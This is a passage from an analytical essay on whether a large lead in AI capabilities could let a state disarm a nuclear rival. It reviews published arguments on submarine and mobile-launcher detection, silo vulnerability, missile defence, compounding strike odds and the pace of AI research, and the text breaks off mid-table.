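In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, is much more willing to predict that a lead would break deterrence. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once. It must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that none of these is physically impossible, but that doing them all on the necessary scale has always cost too much.

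The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on weapons. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. A country that adds 100 missiles spends $100 million, and its rival must spend $1 billion to stop them all. Now suppose the rival has a large lead in AI, which cuts the price of its interceptors to $100,000, while missiles still cost $1 million. Interceptors for the same 100 missiles now cost $10 million. The weaker country can no longer restore deterrence by building more missiles, because each one costs ten times what the rival spends to stop it.

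Pimpale expects such savings by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics, because office work makes up so much of the cost of aerospace equipment. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent, and manufacturing 31 to 51 per cent. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, whose cost is spread over few units. Military equipment costs even more because of extra paperwork and a shortage of workers with security clearances.

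These figures make a large saving plausible, but Pimpale's example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, while the article forecasts that AI could cut costs about tenfold. The table shows the effect of this difference, assuming the rival's missile still costs $1 million and the leader needs one interceptor per missile.

| Change in the leader's costs | Price of an interceptor | Leader's cost for each $1 of new enemy missiles |
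|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 |
| Research and office work become free | $3.1–5.1 million | $3.10–5.10 |
| Tenfold fall | $1 million | $1 |
| Hundredfold fall | $100,000 | $0.10 |

The second row uses the launch companies' accounts. Even if AI did all their research, sales and administration for free, the leader would still lose the exchange. Further savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts, and Pimpale thinks they would, because those costs also include a good deal of engineering and testing. However, a manufacturer that builds tens of thousands of identical interceptors already divides its development costs among all of them, so AI could save less on each one.

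The example shows only how a ratio that protects the weaker side could come to put it at a disadvantage. Its prices are not a guide to what a real defence would cost. At $10 million each, 2,000 interceptors would cost $20 billion, which the United States could easily afford.

The United States faced a similarly bad ratio when Wohlstetter studied its bombers. It escaped by moving much of its force into silos and submarines instead of buying more bombers. A country facing cheap interceptors might likewise switch to weapons that interceptors cannot stop. Pimpale answers that the leader's AI would also let it develop counters to each new defence faster than the weaker side could devise the next one.

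### Two to five years

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable capability. Pimpale describes the analysis as qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret. The scenario assumes AI systems that work around the clock and do almost all routine office work and most programming, but it does not require superhuman AI. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt the build-up.

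The state with the AI lead would also choose when to attack. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so a surprise attacker would face fixed targets in known places and a handful of submarines at sea. This is a serious objection to judging a nuclear force by how well it could hide after a warning.

Physical work limits how far AI can shorten the schedule. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the time the other parts take. If a ten-year weapons programme includes four years of building and testing that cannot go faster, even an infinitely capable AI could not finish the programme in less than four years.

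Pimpale considers several ways the weaker side could respond and expects them mostly to cause delay. The weaker side can build more weapons, but only at an unfavourable ratio. It can sabotage the leader's AI or steal from it, which works best early. It can also threaten to set off bombs designed to spread fallout from its own soil, where interceptors can't stop them. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion, and a threat to poison one's own country is hard to believe.

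A treaty would be better for both sides than war, but a leader that expects its advantage to grow has little reason to accept equal limits. Pimpale thinks the leader would demand large concessions, and that the weaker state should probably accept them because the terms would be worse in a few years. This holds only if the lead keeps growing, so a weaker state that expects to catch up should wait.

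### Do arsenals only buy time?

The blog essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion but is less confident in the strike itself. It argues that deterrence survived earlier inventions because each one arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had acquired a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI could create a similar gap by compressing years or decades of military research. An arsenal then gives its owner time, but that time is useful only if the state has its own AI to improve its forces.

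The forecast therefore differs by country. The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep adding to its defences. Russia has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed, because they have few weapons and often depend on larger states for trade.

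In Russia's case, however, the essay mostly describes decline, not a disarming strike. It forecasts that the leader will outgrow Russia until the Russian state weakens from within, as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union collapsed with thousands of warheads intact, but Waltz never claimed that nuclear weapons could save a government from economic failure.

North Korea is a better test of whether economic weight alone can overcome a nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet have very limited ability to coerce it. China's support also helps North Korea survive, so the case does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

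The essay also suggests that the leading state could make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, while using AI to persuade or mislead its rival's officials. But nobody knows in advance which demand will be one too many, so a state that tried this would enter the kind of contest in risk-taking that Schelling described.

### Why a weaker state might still deter

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued that deterrence would survive, first in the magazine Foreign Affairs and then at greater length on the podcast. They accept that AI could make every part of a nuclear force easier to attack, but they doubt that an attacker could make all the parts fail together. Winter-Levy said that even if AI helped the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's weapons, the remaining tenth would be devastating. A tenth of Russia's deployed warheads is about 180.

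The risks of failure at each task also compound. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success against each of four targets (the submarines, the mobile launchers, the silos and the command system), and that these chances are independent. Its chance of succeeding against all four is only 81 per cent. If AI made success against one target certain, the overall chance would rise only to 86 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance overall, the attacker would need about 99.75 per cent against each target.

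Missile defence could relax this requirement by intercepting any missiles that survived. Pimpale therefore treats it as what makes the plan workable, and much of the technical disagreement is about whether it could ever be good enough.

An attacker also cannot rehearse, because practising against every enemy submarine at once, or testing malware on a real command network, would look like the start of an attack. Planners would have to rely on simulations, whose accuracy is limited by the intelligence available about the enemy's secret systems. More computing power helps less with this problem than with most others, because planners lack information that the enemy is hiding.

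Many countermeasures are cheap and simple. A state can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. It only has to keep the attacker unsure, so it does not need to match the leader's AI. 80,000 Hours' guests concede that these measures have drawbacks, such as more accidents when launchers drive faster. Sagan's evidence also raises doubt about whether the responsible officers would take such precautions in time.

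Finally, someone has to persuade a leader to act. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to believe that no disguise had worked and, on that basis, order hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons fired. Even a convinced president might refuse, as Truman and Eisenhower refused preventive war.

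Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles would weaken that restraint. If they let an attacker use much smaller warheads, a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of the millions that older plans would have killed. This would also weaken Eisenhower's objection to winning a ruined country, but the attacker would still have to occupy the country or let it rebuild.

### AI as a tool of deception

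Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation makes a more fundamental argument for this side. His 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI may do at least as much to mislead analysts as to inform them. People who expect AI to expose every weapon usually assume instead that better analysis brings a commander closer to the truth. Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the same title, explains that Geist thinks the limits of reasoning under uncertainty put total awareness out of reach. Geist's "fog-of-war machines" are systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false radio and radar signals.

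An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how such a system might insert false images into a satellite feed or imitate the voice of someone in the nuclear chain of command. Underwater drones could also copy the behaviour of a missile submarine, so that an enemy would have to follow dozens of contacts to find the real one. Both armies in Ukraine already use many decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signature of real equipment, to make the enemy waste ammunition.

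A leader with better AI could also use it to expose fakes, so Geist's argument does not settle who would win. But the hiding side has an advantage that does not depend on computing power, because it knows which launchers are real, while the searching side rarely learns whether its guesses were right. An AI system trained on staged evidence may learn to recognize the staged patterns instead of real ones. Winter-Levy noted that states could alter their missile tests to mislead such systems.

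Deception would be less useful against an attacker that had spies inside the enemy's organization or had broken into its communications. Tapping the Soviet submarine cable was valuable because the messages on it were genuine. A deceiver therefore has to keep its real plans secret as well as produce convincing fakes.

### How large the gap is now

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Yet the two camps agree more than these forecasts suggest. Pimpale writes that a smaller lead makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve. Lalwani said that a very fast advance in AI "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy considers it critical how fast AI progress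 turns into military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt.

Public evidence suggests that the United States is a few months ahead of China in AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common scale built from many tests. For each open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed American models. It had been 64 days behind when its developer released it a month earlier.

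Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and Pimpale put the American lead over China at seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Some of the apparent parity may therefore come from developers preparing for well-known tests.

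These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. They also do not measure how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run, or how well its armed forces use the model. The Modern War Institute article cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy. A state's ability to absorb these technologies often mattered more than whether it had invented them.

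Governments may not know the size of the gap either, because a breakthrough in AI may leave no physical trace like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test. In 1949, British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting such dust on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it.

### Whether it is growing

The main reason to expect a wider gap is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

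METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

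Acceleration widens the gap only if the rival does not speed up equally. If the leader starts three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival continues at the old one, its lead after a year will be 15 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the lead will still be three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival will cover in six weeks.

So far, Chinese developers seem to have kept up. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the best closed model by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at its release was about half that. But a lag of the same length now represents more progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it makes about as much progress in 93 days as it used to make in six months.

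Pimpale suspects that the leading laboratories are closely matched mainly because researchers change jobs and secrets leak, and that governments will eventually stop the leaks. Anthropic has already become more guarded. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

### Hardware, software and time

A lead of three months, or even ten, is far shorter than the two to five years that Pimpale thinks a leader would need. China would reach the leader's starting point long before the new satellites and interceptors were ready, and its own costs would then fall too. If AI cut the price of both missiles and interceptors tenfold, the leader would again have to spend ten dollars on interceptors to cancel each dollar China spent on missiles. Pimpale's forecast therefore requires the gap to widen to years and stay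 that wide while factories build the satellites and interceptors. That is possible if AI research keeps accelerating in one country alone, but it has not happened yet.

Russia is in a different position because it has almost no frontier AI industry. Pimpale expects it to rely on open models several years behind the leaders. Open-weight models currently lag by much less than that, so Russia could download fairly recent ones if China keeps publishing them. Russia would still need chips to run them and engineers to apply them to weapons.

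Construction time protects the weaker side only against advantages that someone has to build. Winter-Levy points out that rivals could see a network of ocean sensors or a huge missile defence being built and would have time to respond. Pimpale suggests that the leader in AI might disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data centre, but admits that a single spy could ruin the plan.

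By contrast, better software for analysing intelligence that a state already collects might give no outward sign. A lead of a few months could matter here, because the leader would not have to wait for factories. The same may be true of cyberattacks. The leader would still have to test the software, change its plans and train its forces, and Winter-Levy expects armed forces to do this much more slowly than the technology advances. A short lead is therefore most dangerous if it suddenly improves intelligence analysis when the leader already has enough accurate weapons to act on the results.

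### How sure a leader has to be

The two forecasts also differ on how much certainty an attacker would want, which no advance in AI can settle. Most academic theorists think a first strike is pointless unless it destroys practically everything. A rival school, which has long influenced American policy, aims at damage limitation. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they may consider a mostly successful strike worthwhile. Winter-Levy called this a political question because it depends on the leader and the stakes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds, in a reply to a reader, that governments less concerned about their civilians would be willing to strike with a smaller lead.

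For a leader who wants near-certainty, doubt about the machine may matter more than the machine's own estimate. Suppose an AI system gives a strike a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has fooled it, in which case the strike would work only half the time. The overall risk of failure is then about 2.6 per cent, which is too high if the attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the strike, as in the earlier example. Raising the system's stated confidence to 100 per cent would barely reduce this risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of deception.

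A long record of correct predictions about other hidden targets could reduce this doubt.

In Pimpale's less violent alternative, the leader reveals its capability and the rival gives in without a war. The rival's government would then be the one that has to trust the machine. It would have to take an enemy's word that its own submarines and missiles had become useless, though the enemy would have every reason to bluff. The leader could offer proof, for example by publishing the positions of the rival's submarines, but that would show the rival which weapons to move and which methods to defeat.

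## Could hidden and hardened forces all be found and destroyed?

A threat to disarm a rival is of little use unless the leader can find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons. States protect their weapons by hiding or hardening them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that both methods were failing, because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy hardened silos and remote sensing good enough to find hidden launchers. The paper attributed both changes to advances in computing that began long before today's AI.

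Outsiders judge such claims without seeing the secret evidence, and they have been wrong before. Austin Long and Brendan Green write in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that most RAND analysts of the 1950s, including Wohlstetter, thought the United States knew too little about Soviet bomber bases to attack them. Meanwhile, the US government was mapping those bases, partly by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war. In 1960 Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew this, called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks". Published assessments may therefore understate what intelligence agencies can do.

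### Submarines

A submarine at sea gives off several signals, but most of them fade within a short distance. Its steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, which a sensor can detect from about a kilometre away, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Satellite lasers cannot penetrate cloud, which covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Satellite radar can, and it sometimes detects the pattern a wake leaves on the surface, but this is much less likely if the submarine is slow or deep or the wind is strong. Stefanick, who had worked on undersea warfare for four decades, reviewed these methods in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) and found no evidence that any of them could reliably track missile submarines across the open ocean.

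Sound carries further, but not far enough to expose submarines across a whole ocean. Stefanick cites a Chinese estimate of how well American and Japanese equipment could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit from the East China Sea. A long array of hydrophones on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres, depending on the conditions and the kind of sound. An array towed behind a ship would detect it at 1 to 6 kilometres.

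The searcher must also decide whether each faint signal is a submarine. A more sensitive detector misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms, and searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these decisions every hour. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in ten thousand produces a hundred false contacts an hour. Software can link contacts into tracks, but Stefanick points out that it loses the real submarine once false contacts become dense enough, even with unlimited computing power. AI can help by rejecting more of the false contacts, but it cannot recover a signal that the sensors never picked up.

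AI might do better by combining weak evidence from many sources. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a system that would merge sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted messages, with underwater drones carrying many of the sensors. This could work because unrelated sensors rarely make the same mistake at the same time. If three such sensors each raise a false alarm in one test out of a hundred, all three will do so together in about one test out of a million. But a magnetic sensor has to pass within about a kilometre of the submarine, so in most places there would be no magnetic reading to combine with the other evidence.

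Drones could carry sensors closer to a nuclear submarine, but they lack the speed and endurance to follow it for long. Drones that work in groups also have to exchange signals, which can give them away. Stefanick expects drones to help the defender more than the hunter. Russian and Chinese missile submarines usually stay in protected waters near home, called bastions. Drones guarding a bastion can recharge nearby and use loud sonar, because they don't need to hide. A Russian design bureau advertises a drone with a range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine and draw pursuers away. In its own waters, the defender can also collect better data for training AI, because its navy knows which sounds came from its own boats.

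Even a successful search takes time. Stefanick worked through an example in which ten attack submarines look for five missile submarines. They have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five within 180 days, but only about a 10 per cent chance within 60 days. Both results fit a simple formula for the chance of finding one submarine by time *t*:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T*, the average search time, is about 60 days. The chance never reaches 100 per cent, because a moving submarine can slip into water that the searchers have already covered. If AI halved the average search to 30 days, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 48 per cent. Cutting it to six days would make success within 60 days almost certain, but the chance of finding all five within a week would still be only about 15 per cent. The searchers would also have to keep hold of each submarine until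 they had found the last one.

It is easier to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port, or to catch it at a narrow passage. The US Navy did both for years. Soviet missile submarines of the late 1960s had to enter the Atlantic to bring their short-range missiles within reach of the United States, so they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. They were noisy, and a layer of deep water carried their sound hundreds of miles to American hydrophones. Quiet attack submarines then trailed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. Long and Green report that American submarines collided at least three times in 1970 with the boats they were trailing.

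During the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in shallow, defended waters. American crews could still detect them as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said the navy "could do a body count" of Soviet submarines and know exactly where they were.

The United States has since lost some of the advantages that made this possible. The newest Russian missile submarines seem to be nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and it would want them for many other tasks in a war. The Navy also used to learn a great deal from cables it had tapped without Soviet knowledge. AI might restore this last advantage most easily, because breaking into a rival's communications does not require new sensors in the ocean.

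Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. He expects this because underwater search will always be uncertain, and because Russia and China will improve their technology in parallel with the United States. A large AI capability gap would undermine his assumption of parallel progress but would not change the physics of the sea. He was considering neural networks that classify sonar signals, whereas superhuman AI might design a new kind of sensor. Even then, the country ahead in AI would have to spread that sensor across an ocean while the defender tried to jam it, deceive it or cut its communications. The defender would therefore probably adapt faster at sea, as long as it knew that something had changed.

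None of this protects submarines in port. The United States has 14 missile submarines and keeps at least five on patrol, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Columbia Submarine Fleet Production Should Be Radically Expanded*. A country with few submarines at sea may gain more by keeping one more on patrol than by making them all quieter.

### Mobile launchers

AI can help more with finding forces on land, where satellites and aircraft can at least see the roads. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives other countries pictures for training image-recognition software. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, argues that AI and data analysis are making mobile missiles steadily easier to find.

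An attacker with nuclear weapons can target a mobile launcher without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area it could have reached since it was last sighted. In open country, this area grows with the square of both the launcher's speed and the time since the sighting. If AI halves that time, the area shrinks to a quarter, but it returns to its original size if the crew drives twice as fast.

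The attacking missile's flight time limits what faster analysis can achieve. Suppose analysts take an hour to identify a launcher, and a missile takes another half hour to arrive. If AI cuts the analysis to six minutes, the total delay falls from 90 minutes to 36, and the area to be bombarded shrinks about sixfold. Without the flight time, it would have shrunk a hundredfold. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast would arrive sooner, so faster analysis would shrink the area by a larger factor.

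In the best-known wartime attempt to hunt mobile launchers, the United States and its allies flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 without a single confirmed kill. Long and Green consider this a poor guide to a nuclear attack. Nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and the crews communicated by landline and courier instead of radio. The pilots were using conventional weapons, so they had to locate each launcher more precisely than a nuclear attack would require. Intercontinental missiles also need much larger vehicles than Scuds do.

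The United States had prepared more thoroughly for Soviet launchers. In July 1985 President Reagan signed a directive that called for an urgent programme to attack them. The Soviet SS-25 missile weighed more than 100 tons, so its launcher could use only certain roads. It travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, who might use their radios on the way. An intelligence agency that listened for months could learn which messages went with which hiding places. Long and Green suspect that this monitoring worked quite well, but much of their evidence is indirect because the relevant pages of the official history are still secret. The official goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, which would have been far from disarming it.

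AI is well suited to this kind of pattern-finding. Recording the patterns takes a long time, but a state that already had years of images and intercepts could reanalyse them as soon as its software improved.

Thomas MacDonald, a physical scientist who studies nuclear policy, is more optimistic about hiding. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, he modelled how several remote sensing technologies might work together and concluded that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep launchers survivable today. He expects technical countermeasures, some already in use, to protect launchers into the near future. His doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or readily available measures can defeat tracking by radar satellites.

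Netting over a road is a cheap way to hide mobile launchers. An attacker who loses sight of a launcher under the net has to watch every exit by satellite, and may lose it again at the next covered stretch. Crews can also move launchers in short bursts when surveillance is poor. If ten real launchers travel among ninety convincing decoys, an attacker has to track and destroy a hundred vehicles.

MacDonald's findings mainly concern remote sensing. An attacker that also uses stealthy drones, ground sensors and intercepted messages has more chances to find a launcher again after it disappears. Long and Green describe sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and they think agents might even attach tracking devices to launchers. Covering a launcher with a net does little against either kind of device.

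Pimpale expects satellites and AI to find most launchers that have left their garrisons, but accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. A defender can usually change its launchers' driving routines faster than an attacker can field new sensors, but this advantage is smaller if the attacker already has sensors in place and needs only better software. None of these measures helps while the launchers are in their garrisons.

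### Silos

Attackers already know where silos are, so AI helps them less against silos than against mobile weapons. Whether a silo survives depends mainly on how close the warhead lands. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving the miss distance has the same effect as increasing the power eightfold. Leitenberg (2026) explains that strengthening a silo to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch can probably prevent an attacker from destroying it, if the missile's accuracy and power stay the same.

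Silos were losing their protection decades before modern AI because missiles were becoming more accurate. Pimpale mentions a secret 1983 American study that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. A state without an AI lead can exploit this weakness too.

Having many silos still helps. Suppose that each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and that an attacker sends two to each of the 400 American silos that hold missiles. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, four silos would survive on average, and the attack would use 800 warheads, nearly half of Russia's deployed total. A third warhead for each silo would reduce the average to 0.4. A fault common to all the attacking missiles could leave many more silos intact.

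A government can also save its silo missiles by launching them on warning of an attack. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. If so, launch on warning would be too slow against such an attack. It would not meet Waltz's requirements even if there were enough time.

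Countries with missiles in silos also adapt slowly. They can dig more silos than they have missiles, so that an attacker wastes warheads on empty ones, or they can move missiles onto trucks and submarines. Either change takes years, and the construction is visible to satellites.

### Bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. The aircraft were easy to find because they stood in the open at known bases. Leitenberg counts large air bases among the "soft" targets of a counterforce attack. Because the drones were already inside Russia, its air defences could do little to keep them out.

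AI could make such attacks more dangerous by letting drones recognize aircraft and finish an attack after jamming has cut their radio link. But small drones cannot crush a silo, reach a submerged submarine, or hit bombers that have already taken off. Russia did not answer with nuclear weapons, so a conventional attack can destroy part of a nuclear arsenal without provoking nuclear retaliation, at least when the damage is limited.

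Bomber forces can adapt faster than silo forces if their commanders choose to scatter the aircraft, build shelters or keep some crews ready to fly. Wohlstetter was analysing bomber shelters in the 1950s, yet Russia still had bombers in the open more than three years into a major war. This supports Sagan's view that military organizations can neglect precautions that are plainly in their country's interest.

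### How the odds combine

In the earlier example of Waltz's ten weapons, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one would destroy all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for a much better attacker, and the chance per weapon an attacker would need to have a 90 or 99 per cent chance of destroying every weapon. The table assumes that each weapon is a separate target and that the chances are independent.

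| Weapons | Chance of destroying all at 99% each | Average number left at 99% each | Success rate needed per weapon for 90% overall | Success rate needed per weapon for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 98.95% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 99.99% | 99.999% |

If AI raised the chance of destroying each weapon from 90 to 99 per cent, an arsenal of ten would probably lose every weapon, while an arsenal of a hundred would still probably have at least one left. The attacker can improve its odds by sending several warheads to each target, but only against launchers it has located.

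AI also makes it less likely that the searches for each weapon would succeed or fail independently, because one system might locate every weapon from the same data. Suppose this system is right nine times in ten, and a strike destroys nearly everything when it is right. The chance of success is then close to 90 per cent whether the defender has ten weapons or a thousand, so buying more weapons of the same kind would hardly help.

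Even so, the attacker would face a 10 per cent risk of failure, ten times the 1 per cent threshold worked out earlier for a cautious attacker. Failure would probably be worse, too. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a hundred weapons usually misses only one or two when it fails. If the attacker instead suffers a common-cause failure, because a single system has misread its data, dozens might survive.

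The attacker would also struggle to prove that its system was reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 correct results in a row, in tests that resembled the real attack. It could practise on its own submarines and trucks, but these might not behave like an enemy's in a crisis.

A defender can make the attacker's chances of destroying each weapon more independent again by using different kinds of weapons with separate communications. This protection fails if the attacker breaks into a headquarters that has all their locations.

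### Large arsenals and small ones

Lieber and Press (2016) argued that mutual destruction may be a fact for some pairs of nuclear states but not others. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads, so a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave about 18. Long and Green take no position on whether the United States could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union, but they think the intelligence methods the US developed would be more useful against today's smaller arsenals.

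China is moving out of the group of states with small arsenals. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and by 2026 its stockpile had reached 620. The more of these warheads China puts on separate submarines and trucks, the less it has to rely on any one method of hiding them.

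The other nuclear states are more exposed than their warhead totals suggest, because one site can hold many warheads. The 2026 estimates list no deployed warheads for Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, which suggests that most of their weapons are in storage. If a state keeps fifty warheads at five sites, an attacker that knows the sites has only five targets. Long and Green also note that stealthy American drones have flown over Pakistan and Iran undetected, although one crashed in Iran in 2011. They think such aircraft could watch mobile missiles continuously in countries with limited air defences, including North Korea.

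A small submarine force has a different weakness. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarines the most survivable but also the most brittle part of the American arsenal, because losing one boat means losing all its missiles at once. Britain, which relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent, normally keeps one on patrol. An attacker that followed that boat from port could disarm Britain by sinking it and destroying the others at their base, without being able to find submarines anywhere in the ocean. If the attacker lost track of the boat, it would have to search the ocean for it.

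Waltz's claim that a few weapons are enough is weakest against a rival with a large lead in AI. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* summarizes the optimists' reply that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. But the chance of retaliation can become too small to deter. If an attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of ten separate weapons, the risk of missing at least one falls to 1 per cent, the cautious attacker's threshold.

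A small nuclear state could respond by hiding each warhead in a separate place and adding decoys. That would protect the force better, but more people would have custody of the weapons, and the weapons would be harder to guard. The state might therefore meet Waltz's requirement of survival at the expense of control. It would also have fewer missiles left to fire after an attack than a large power would, which would make them easier to intercept.

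## Could retaliation be blocked by missile defence or cyberattack?

A first strike that misses some weapons can still succeed if the attacker shoots down whatever the victim fires back or blocks the order to fire. Waltz named a breakthrough in missile defence as the one technical advance that could upset the nuclear balance. Wohlstetter had already listed enemy defences and broken communications among the hurdles to retaliation.

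### Where a shield can stop a missile

After a first strike, the state that attacked has to defend itself against retaliation. It can try to stop a ballistic missile at any of three stages.

During the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for a few minutes. Their bright exhaust makes the missile easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so a single hit can stop them all. But the missile is usually over its owner's territory, so an interceptor has to be based nearby or already be passing overhead in orbit.

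The warheads then enter the midcourse phase, coasting through space for about 20 minutes. This gives interceptors time to fly a long way to meet them, so one or two bases can cover a whole country. But space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon shaped like a warhead keeps pace with the real one.

In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away the light decoys. By then, Pimpale estimates, the defence has less than 30 seconds left to intercept the warheads, and each battery can protect only the area around it.

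The retaliating state can also saturate the defence by sending more objects than there are interceptors. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an extra decoy often costs much less than an extra interceptor.

### The present American system

The United States has one system for stopping intercontinental missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California (CSIS, *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*). Collins (2026), the general who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the system's task is to defeat long-range missiles from rogue states.

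Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. The Missile Defense Agency's figures can look much better, with 92 successes in 112 intercept attempts between 2001 and 2021, but that total includes systems designed for shorter-range missiles, which are easier to hit. In *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014), Laura Grego, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, looked separately at the 17 tests of the long-range system. The agency counted nine of them as successes and Grego counted eight.

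Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, four will all miss about 4 per cent of the time, so the chance of stopping the warhead is 96 per cent. This is roughly where President Trump's 2017 claim of 97 per cent came from. But at four per warhead, the whole stock is enough for only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63 per cent. The table shows how the odds change as more objects arrive, assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently.

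| What arrives | Interceptors per object | Chance of stopping every warhead | Average number of warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 warheads | 4 | 63% | 0.5 |
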